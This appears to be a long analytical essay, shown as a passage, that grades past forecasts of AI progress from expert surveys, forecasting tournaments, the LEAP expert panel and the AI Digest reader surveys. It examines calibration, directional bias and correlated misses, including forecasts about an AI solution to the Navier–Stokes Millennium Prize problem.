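Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers from 2016 on all 32 tasks. He checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" meant achievable within a year, he compared this count with the number of tasks respondents had expected to become feasible in the first five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine, and he judged that ten had become feasible.

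The respondents' 2016 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Even a factor of 1.2 made the score worse in both directions (0.25 and 0.24). As of early 2023, then, the forecasts had no obvious bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

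The respondents' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but 0.25 is easy to beat when only ten of the 32 tasks were achieved. Giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so the respondents did well to get the total nearly right. But their views about which tasks would come first did little to improve their score.

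They did have some idea of the order. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score got much worse, rising from 0.21 to 0.31. His shuffle was unlucky, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than the original score.

Levermore suspected that his method was unfair to the respondents because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task 10% by year five and 50% by year ten, he counted it as 10% at five and a half years. The rounding matters little, since drawing straight lines between the stated points to estimate that probability gives a score of about 0.22.

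Alexander graded the same forecasts by comparing each task's median year with the year it was achieved. He counted six tasks that the respondents had expected too early and six they had expected too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between its 10% and 90% years. The respondents had been 90% sure that AI would play it better than the best humans by 2022, and it did not. Alexander calls these ranges 90% intervals, but they are 80% intervals. Most of them ended years after he did his grading, so he could not yet tell whether those tasks would arrive too late.

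### The same tasks in 2022

The 2022 respondents look much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks by the time he wrote. All nine came before the respondents' median year, and eight came before the 10% year.

The count of nine early tasks and no late ones is weak evidence, because the survey was about a year old and the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so no task could yet have been late. A more informative comparison is between the number of tasks achieved in that time and the number expected. AI had already achieved three of the nine before the survey began, which leaves six of the other 29. If the respondents had given each of those 29 just under a 10% chance of being achieved in that time, they would have expected about three. But ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, accounted for five of the six, so the respondents were surprised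 once or twice rather than six times.

The three tasks that AI had already achieved are better evidence, because luck had nothing to do with them. The AI Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion and other top players in 2019. Alexander's judges considered the survey's poker milestone met, but the 2022 respondents expected it to arrive in 2027. They expected AI to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done both in 2021. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. However, they also expected the five tasks that ChatGPT would soon achieve to take between four and ten years, about as long as they gave any other task of that kind.

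Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not impossible says "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone kept their original dates. The date for the median task moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because the numbers that sounded reasonable happened to fit the next few years.

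Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but they found that authors from the original two held similar views to the rest, so the change in who was invited probably doesn't explain the shift.

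A 13-year shift does not prove that the earlier forecast was overconfident. Well-calibrated forecasters revise their forecasts when they learn something, and the less certain they are, the larger the revisions they should expect. On average, the square of the change in a forecaster's expected date should equal the fall in the variance of their forecast. If the 79 years between the 20% and 80% points for all tasks came from a normal distribution, its standard deviation would be about 47 years. A 13-year change would then correspond to removing about 8% of the variance (13² ÷ 47²), which seems a reasonable amount to learn in a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The real curve is skewed, so this is only a rough guide, but the revision would not have shocked someone who in 2022 had considered the whole curve rather than only the 2060 date.

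### What had happened by late 2026

Most of the later forecasts cannot be checked yet. The 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and many of those forecasts have seven years left to run. The tasks they thought at least 50% likely by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that by April 2026 AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours, so both milestones have probably been met or nearly met. If so, they came at most a few years before 2028, which is not very surprising given the forecasts.

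The clear misses are in mathematics. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of AI proving theorems publishable in top journals 22 years away, in about 2045. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so this milestone came about 19 years before the median date. (The respondents to the 2024 survey were further off still on famous unsolved problems, which they expected to last until about 2054.)

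The 2016 respondents had expected the theorems even later, but with a wide range. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2066 and 90% by 2106. The milestone arrived at the early edge of that range, 40 years before the 50% date. Whether the 2023 range was too narrow depends on how much probability that survey's respondents gave to the first three years.

The 2016 survey is also most informative to check now, in 2026, because the respondents gave 15 of the 32 tasks a 50% chance of being feasible within exactly ten years. They should therefore have expected seven or eight of these to be feasible by now. Levermore had already counted six by early 2023. The other nine include composing a top-40 song, assembling any Lego set and beating a human in a five-kilometre race. The forecasts were about right if AI has since achieved one or two of these nine, but too slow if it has achieved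 most of them.

### Whether harder milestones are worse judged

The respondents' own dates give a measure of each task's difficulty from before the outcomes were known. Of the tasks in Levermore's table, the 2016 respondents thought eight were at least 50% likely to be achieved by his cut-off and the other 24 less likely. With probabilities read off straight lines as before, they gave the eight nearer tasks an average chance of 63%, and 50% were achieved. They gave the 24 more distant tasks an average chance of 17%, and 25% were achieved.

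The forecasts were overconfident in both groups: they overstated the chance of success by 13 points on the nearer tasks and understated it by 8 points on the distant ones. If distant tasks are the hard ones, this is the reverse of the hard-easy effect. But well-calibrated forecasters would see gaps at least this large about a third of the time on the nearer tasks and a fifth of the time on the distant ones, even if the tasks were independent. Grouping forecasts by their own values also tends to make random error look like overconfidence. A better test would use the dates from respondents who saw one wording to decide which tasks were hard, then check the calibration of respondents who saw the other.

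The tasks were not independent either. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. By the same straight-line method, the respondents expected about three of the seven tasks that involved winning or playing games to be achieved, but only poker was. They expected two of the six tasks that involved writing code, sorting lists, answering questions or writing an essay to be achieved, and five were. The 32 tasks are better thought of as a few groups of related tasks, each of which progressed faster or slower than expected.

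Forecasts for the most distant tasks had unusually large revisions. In 2016 the respondents put three tasks at least 30 years away: proving publishable theorems, matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest and writing a bestselling novel. In 2022 the median dates for these tasks moved 29, 24 and 14 years earlier, while the dates for most other tasks moved later. AI then proved publishable theorems before even the revised date of 2037. This suggests that the median dates were furthest off for the tasks respondents thought most distant, and that those dates were too late. But two of the three tasks are in mathematics, so a single run of progress in that field could explain both.

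### Who answered, and who judged the answers

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. This matters more for the questions about risk than for the dates, and the invitation didn't mention risk. The clearest bias Grace found in the dates makes the average too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. Even if they made up half of those invited, correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier (0.16 × 0.5 × 11). Researchers may also have stayed away for reasons nobody measured, but a bias would have to be very large to match the 17-year gap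 between the two wordings.

Deciding which tasks AI has achieved is a bigger problem. Levermore counted ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. If the correct count were seven, the 2016 respondents would have expected slightly too much progress, and if it were fifteen, far too little. He thought his total was probably too low because he counted only public achievements. Alexander marked two tasks, transcribing speech and making a new video from a different angle, as achieved when he graded the 2016 forecasts but as not achieved when he graded the 2022 ones.

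When they graded the 2016 forecasts, Levermore and Alexander disagreed about only one task, writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander thought AI had done this by 2023, but Levermore didn't. With Levermore's rounding, changing that verdict raises the respondents' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, about as much as moving all 32 dates by a factor of 1.2.

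## Tournaments and panels: questions that resolve within a few years

Tournaments and panels leave less room for such disagreements, because the organisers usually specify in advance what counts as success and who decides. They also often pay forecasters for accuracy, which the researcher surveys did not. Three of these exercises have produced enough results to examine: a tournament in 2022, a monthly panel that began in 2025, and an online survey about what would happen in AI during 2025.

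### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on at least one of the threats. The organisers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about these threats could change each other's minds, and whether the people who did best on short-term questions had different views about the long term.

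*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another debate, after which everyone gave new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' accuracy. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

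The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 by the organisers' later count, presumably because many of them asked about several dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four results in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
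| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results were related, since a language model that gets better at one of these tests usually gets better at the others. At the opposite extreme, a single advance might have settled all four questions. The chance of all four happening could then be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' record on AI therefore looks poor on either assumption, while the experts may just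 have been unlucky. The tournament had other resolved questions about AI progress, and these four may stand out partly because their results were so surprising.

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

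The experts thus expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about the climate technologies. Across the resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts' better forecasts on AI are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better, because a general habit of expecting fast change would have helped them just as much. (The AI experts and the climate experts were probably different people, so the habit would have to be common among experts on new technologies.)

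### Losing to "no change"

The organisers also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, but they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Even a perfect forecaster would often lose to a rule that always predicts "no change" on questions like these. Suppose someone correctly gives a 2% chance to each of twenty independent disasters. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, and then a rule that always answers 0% scores better on every question. The rule's advantage is only 0.0004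 of a Brier point per question, and it loses overall if even one disaster happens. But anyone who checks only which of the two scored better, and not by how much, will usually conclude that the rule did.

Participants were right to think that most of these events would not happen. They may still have assigned the events too much probability, which would be underconfidence on easy questions, but scoring worse than a forecast of "no change" doesn't prove that they did.

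The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat a forecast that the trend would continue. The median was probably more accurate than individuals partly because it ignores a few extreme answers. If nine people give a disaster a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 30%, and the disaster doesn't happen, their average Brier score is 0.0091 while the median scores 0.0001. A median can't help when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

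### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

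Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or less than nine minutes per question, including time to write an explanation. Their forecasts therefore reflect some thought, but not the extended research that went into forecasts in the 2022 tournament. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from AI seriously, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Giving their answers less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

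For many quantities the panel gives a median and a 50% range. One of the first questions was about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult original mathematics problems, at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score when the question opened was 19%. The table shows the medians of the experts' answers, with results from Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and from Todd.

| End of | Median | 50% range | Best score so far |
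|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was just inside the range. The 2027 forecast was much worse. A beta curve fitted to its three numbers, similar to those Murphy and colleagues fit to individual forecasts, gives only a 1% or 2% chance of a score of 94% or higher, and AI reached that score more than a year early. The 2030 forecast looks better, with 94% only just outside its range, mostly because scores cannot go above 100%, so a forecast with a median of 75% can't be far too low. If the experts were scored instead on the year they expected AI to pass 90%, they would be off by several years.

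The panel's forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

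The set had only fifteen problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so beating a five-year forecast within weeks is less impressive than it sounds. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Five out of fifteen is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. Still, forecasters were predicting the best score, not the true success rate, and they could see how few problems there were. Since each extra problem would add almost seven percentage points, and many models would attempt the set, they had good reason to give high scores more probability. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of fifteen.

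In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR's tests. METR calls this length a model's time horizon. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

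The experts' median forecast implied that the time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold a year. In 2025, one panel member had written that METR's results implied growth of 4-fold to 10-fold a year, and Murphy and colleagues commented that the true rate was probably in that range. Starting from 1.5 hours, those rates give 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert therefore expected the trend to slow, or was not using it. Todd, a panel member who had forecast six hours with a range of about five to nine, thought in October that his forecast was on track.

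The panel's forecast about AI at work was closer. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, with a 50% range from 2.5% to 6%. The actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. The forecast was too low, perhaps mostly because of the baseline the experts were given rather than their judgement. The organisers had told them that the share in 2024 was about 2%, but the economists behind that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts had expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, the share grew by only about 40%, so the experts overestimated its growth even though their forecast for 2025 was too low.

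Company revenue grew faster than forecast. According to Todd, the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar extrapolation.) Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for a wider group of AI companies may turn out too high. He notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

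The panel's largest error may be about mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and notes that formal validation could take several years.

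Some of those low probabilities may reflect the delay in awarding the prize. Several forecasters pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and award, and that the only prize awarded so far took more than seven. Someone who thought the question required an official award could have given 10% for 2027 while thinking that a solution was much more likely. Others doubted AI's abilities, saying, for example, that current models can't do creative mathematics. But a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

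A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating AI research over the following two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they described, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

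### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers in late 2024 to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, about three-quarters of whom had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

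They could add an 80% range to each forecast, and did so a little over a third of the time. The last column gives the share of these ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
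| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks. Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result. The figure for OSWorld may be too favorable, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66% to 73% after publishing its analysis and may not have recalculated the ranges.

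The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by coincidence, because early and late respondents made errors that cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, was in the first group. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts dated from 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement.

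Revenue was the worst miss, and the starting figure again explains part of it. The survey gave the three companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated figure, or about $16 billion. The same growth from the later figure would have given about $22 billion. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. The old starting figure and faster growth than expected each account for a factor of about 1.4.

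Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to conclude much. If the ratings were independent and the probabilities were right, all three would go up about 12% of the time. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help people without much expertise. Some forecasters also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report an increase.

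AI Digest has since run a survey for 2026, which will show whether the same or similar people forecast as well after another year of fast progress. The o3 case suggests that the results will be more informative if the organisers separate forecasts made before major announcements from those made after.

### Were the forecasts worse on hard questions?

Looking for the hard-easy effect requires sorting the questions by something forecasters could see when they answered. In the 2022 tournament, they could see that some questions were about new technologies with a short record, such as language models and carbon capture, while others were about rare events or quantities that had been changing slowly for years. The large misses were all on new technologies. This fits the hard half of the effect, at least if the published examples are typical of the new-technology questions that have resolved. There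 is much less evidence for the easy half, since one would usually expect calibrated forecasters to lose to a forecast of "no change" too.

The panel's FrontierMath forecasts allow a cleaner comparison, because the benchmark and the people stay the same and only the horizon changes. The experts did acceptably when forecasting about six months ahead and badly when forecasting more than two years ahead. They also disagreed more about the longer forecast, so they could have seen that it was harder. The middle half of their median forecasts ran from 27% to 38% for 2025 and from 41% to 70% for 2027. Their individual ranges were also wider for 2027, but not nearly wide enough. However, this evidence covers only one benchmark and a single burst of progress in mathematics.

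Other forecasts from the same panel don't fit this pattern. The METR question had a horizon of only eight months and a well-known trend to extrapolate, so it should have been easy, yet AI almost reached the experts' median before the survey closed. The AI Digest forecasters also predicted the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 more accurately than the panel did, although most of them forecast about a year ahead and the panel about half that. This may be partly because AI Digest gave its forecasters OpenAI's own score for o3 as a starting figure, while the panel saw a lower one from Epoch AI's tests.

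In the AI Digest survey, forecasters could extrapolate from past scores on the five benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that the two real-world questions, on revenue and public concern, were harder because they lacked such good data. The 80% ranges support this, since 81% contained the result on the benchmarks and only 65% did on the real-world questions. But the difference could partly be chance, because there were only two real-world questions and all forecasts on a question were scored against the same outcome. Two of the seven questions picked at random would have average coverage that low about one time in ten. The stale revenue figure, which was the organisers' mistake, also accounts for some of the gap.

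Progress on tasks that are very hard for AI can be quite predictable. A question is hard to forecast when the available evidence gives little indication of the answer. FrontierMath had the hardest problems of the five benchmarks, but forecasters did worse on Cybench, where some of them gave too much weight to how hard the tasks looked and to the possibility that companies would not disclose high scores.

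The pattern therefore appears in parts of all three exercises, but the questions that show it are not independent. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament mostly reflect the unexpected progress of language models. The two climate results may both reflect how slowly heavy industry adopts new technology. The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize Problem results both reflect AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, and the two revenue questions concern largely the same companies in consecutive years. That leaves about four separate developments, but detecting even a 15-point gap in calibration takes about 70 independent questions. Even if all four had fallen outside the middle half of everyone's forecasts, this would happen to calibrated forecasters one time in sixteen. These four also drew attention partly because they were surprising.

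More independent evidence will come from questions that are still open. The panel's experts expect driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the superforecasters expect 2%. The outcome depends on regulators, factories and bad weather as well as AI. The panel has also forecast AI's share of electricity use and of new drug sales in 2027. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

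## Ranges too narrow or expectations too slow

Most recent forecasts that missed on AI predicted slower progress than occurred. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field an anomaly because techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail on AI, and top forecasters underestimate its speed every year. These forecasters may have been too sure of their forecasts, or they may share a bias towards slow progress. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem, since an unusual run of events can surprise even good forecasters.

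Forecasters who are overconfident should widen their ranges, and those who consistently expect progress to be slower than it is should forecast earlier dates. But if they were only unlucky, either change would make their next forecasts worse.

### What each explanation requires

Forecasters can be called overconfident only if results fell where they had put very little probability, and did so on enough separate questions to rule out bad luck. Individual examples are easy to find. The expert panel's 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, for instance, gave a 1% or 2% chance to a score that AI has since reached. But people remember such forecasts because they failed, and the same few developments in AI settled most of the questions, so the misses are not independent.

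Forecasters have a directional bias only if their misses lean one way even on questions that weren't chosen for being surprising, and if a lasting habit causes the lean. Year-end benchmark scores are a fair test, because a forecast can be too high as easily as too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly good. Alexander's "every year" is therefore too strong, although the survey's respondents were unusually bullish about AI.

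Todd draws on his own mistakes to suggest two habits that could cause a lasting bias. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who thinks in percentage points expects 10% after three more years, while someone who thinks in doublings expects 32%. As long as the doubling lasts, the percentage-point forecast is too low, and by more at longer horizons. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. If other forecasters also corrected them, moving their new forecasts earlier to make up for old errors would overcorrect.

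The panel's forecasts for 2030 also leaned towards slow progress. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios to their experts. The average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow one, in which AI would hardly improve on its 2025 abilities, and 23% to the rapid one. After the 2026 results in mathematics, the slow scenario looks much less likely than 28%.

Nothing went wrong with the forecasts only if the low probabilities were reasonable given what people knew and the misses came from a single unusual run. Repeated misses in the same direction would count against this, because good forecasters who learn that they expected too little should revise until their next error is equally likely to be in either direction. The participants in the 2022 tournament expected too little of language models, and three years later the panel expected too little in mathematics. But two such misses,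 with a fairly well-forecast year between them, are weak evidence of a pattern. If errors in each direction were equally likely, both would be on the slow side one time in four.

### The Millennium Prize problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the singularity.

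Three groups had given such a result a low probability or a late date. Their forecasts cover periods of very different lengths, so converting each one to a constant monthly chance makes them easier to compare. A probability p over m months corresponds to a monthly chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/m).

| Forecast | Made in | Monthly chance | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: 50% by about 2054 | December 2024 | 0.2% | AI becomes able to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem |
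| Expert panel: 10% by the end of 2027 | August–September 2025 | 0.4% | The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, credibly reports that AI solved one or gave substantial help |
| Top forecasters: 5% by the end of 2026 | Summer 2026 | 0.9% | AI solves one |

The monthly chance rose more than fourfold in a year and a half, although different people made the forecasts. With a constant monthly chance within each forecast, 50% by 2054 implies about 4% by September 2026, and so does 10% by the end of 2027. A median that is 28 years too late is therefore about as surprising as a 5% forecast for something that happened. The three forecasts are of the same event, so they amount to one surprise.

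The wording of the researchers' survey matches the event most closely. It required only that a leading lab could solve such a problem within a year, so the milestone arguably arrived in 2025. Strict wording can't explain the late date either. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, yet its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance before 2030.

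The panel's question is still open. Murphy and colleagues did not require that anyone receive the prize, but the answer for 2027 will be no unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute by the end of that year. Some panellists read the question more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's paper, says he took "solved" to mean meeting the Clay Institute's conditions for the prize. These include publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

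Mayland's 2% is almost no evidence of how capable he expected AI to be. He reads the question as requiring two years to pass after publication, so a yes by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, and he must have given at least a 40% chance to a solution by then. Spread evenly over the months from September 2025, this comes to about 14% by September 2026, three times the panel's figure. He may well get an excellent score for 2027 even though AI has solved a problem, because the two years will not have passed.

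The median expert doesn't seem to have reasoned this way. The panel's median answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040 (10%, 20% and 60%) imply monthly chances of about 0.4% until the end of 2027, 0.3% for the next three years and 0.6% after that. If most experts had applied the two-year rule, the monthly chance would be far lower before the end of 2027 than just after it, as it is for Mayland, whose monthly chance rises about nineteenfold. The delay in awarding the prize therefore probably explains some of the lowest forecasts but not the median. This inference is rough, because medians of separate answers need not describe any one person.

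The 5% forecast is the most recent of the three, so it had the most evidence behind it. If the question required confirmation from the institute within the year, 5% was high. If it required only a solution, as Alexander describes it, the forecast was a miss, but events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 5% happen one time in twenty.

Some facts suggest that 5% was reasonable. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August, so nobody could have tested it in early summer. On 1 September OpenAI set it to work on all six unsolved problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Outsiders could hardly have known better than the people who had the model.

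But forecasters always have to allow for models that don't exist yet, and this question was easier to satisfy than it looked. AI needed to solve only one of six problems. If the six were independent and equally likely to be solved, a 5% chance of solving at least one would mean a chance of less than 0.9% for each. The Navier–Stokes problem also has four official versions, and settling any one would count. According to Scientific American, the official equations include a term for an outside force, which most experts leave out because they assumed it made no difference. In the last few years, two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked out how that term might make the equations break down. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid driven by such a force. A forecaster who asked only whether AI could do the deepest mathematics would have missed this easier route.

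On a related question, forecasters did better. isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Before the proof, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. That is a respectable forecast for something that happened, and it suggests that they misjudged how soon a solution would come more than whether AI could find one.

Asked how his forecast might turn out to be wrong, Mayland thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. Someone who believes this should raise the forecast until the two errors seem equally likely.

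### Four misses or one

The superforecasters' probabilities imply that the four AI results that surprised them in the 2022 tournament had a joint chance of about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent, and at most 2.3% if one cause drove them all. The true figure is probably in between. For example, suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 10% chance to a burst of progress in language models that would make all four results more likely. If the burst happened, the forecaster would give an 80% chance to the result on competition mathematics, 60% to the one on exam questions, 95% to the one on long texts and 20% to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With suitably small chances if there were no burst, these numbers match all four of the superforecasters' probabilities. The chance of all four results is then about 0.9%, which is about 300 times as high as if they were independent.

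In the example, once AI reached the competition mathematics score, the forecaster should have raised the chance that a burst was under way from 10% to 86%, and the forecast for Olympiad gold from 2.3% to about 17%. Related questions provide less evidence about a forecaster's calibration, but the forecaster can use the first results to revise forecasts for the questions still open.

Statisticians express the loss of evidence as an effective sample size. If n outcomes are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation r, their average varies as much as the average of this many independent outcomes:

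effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

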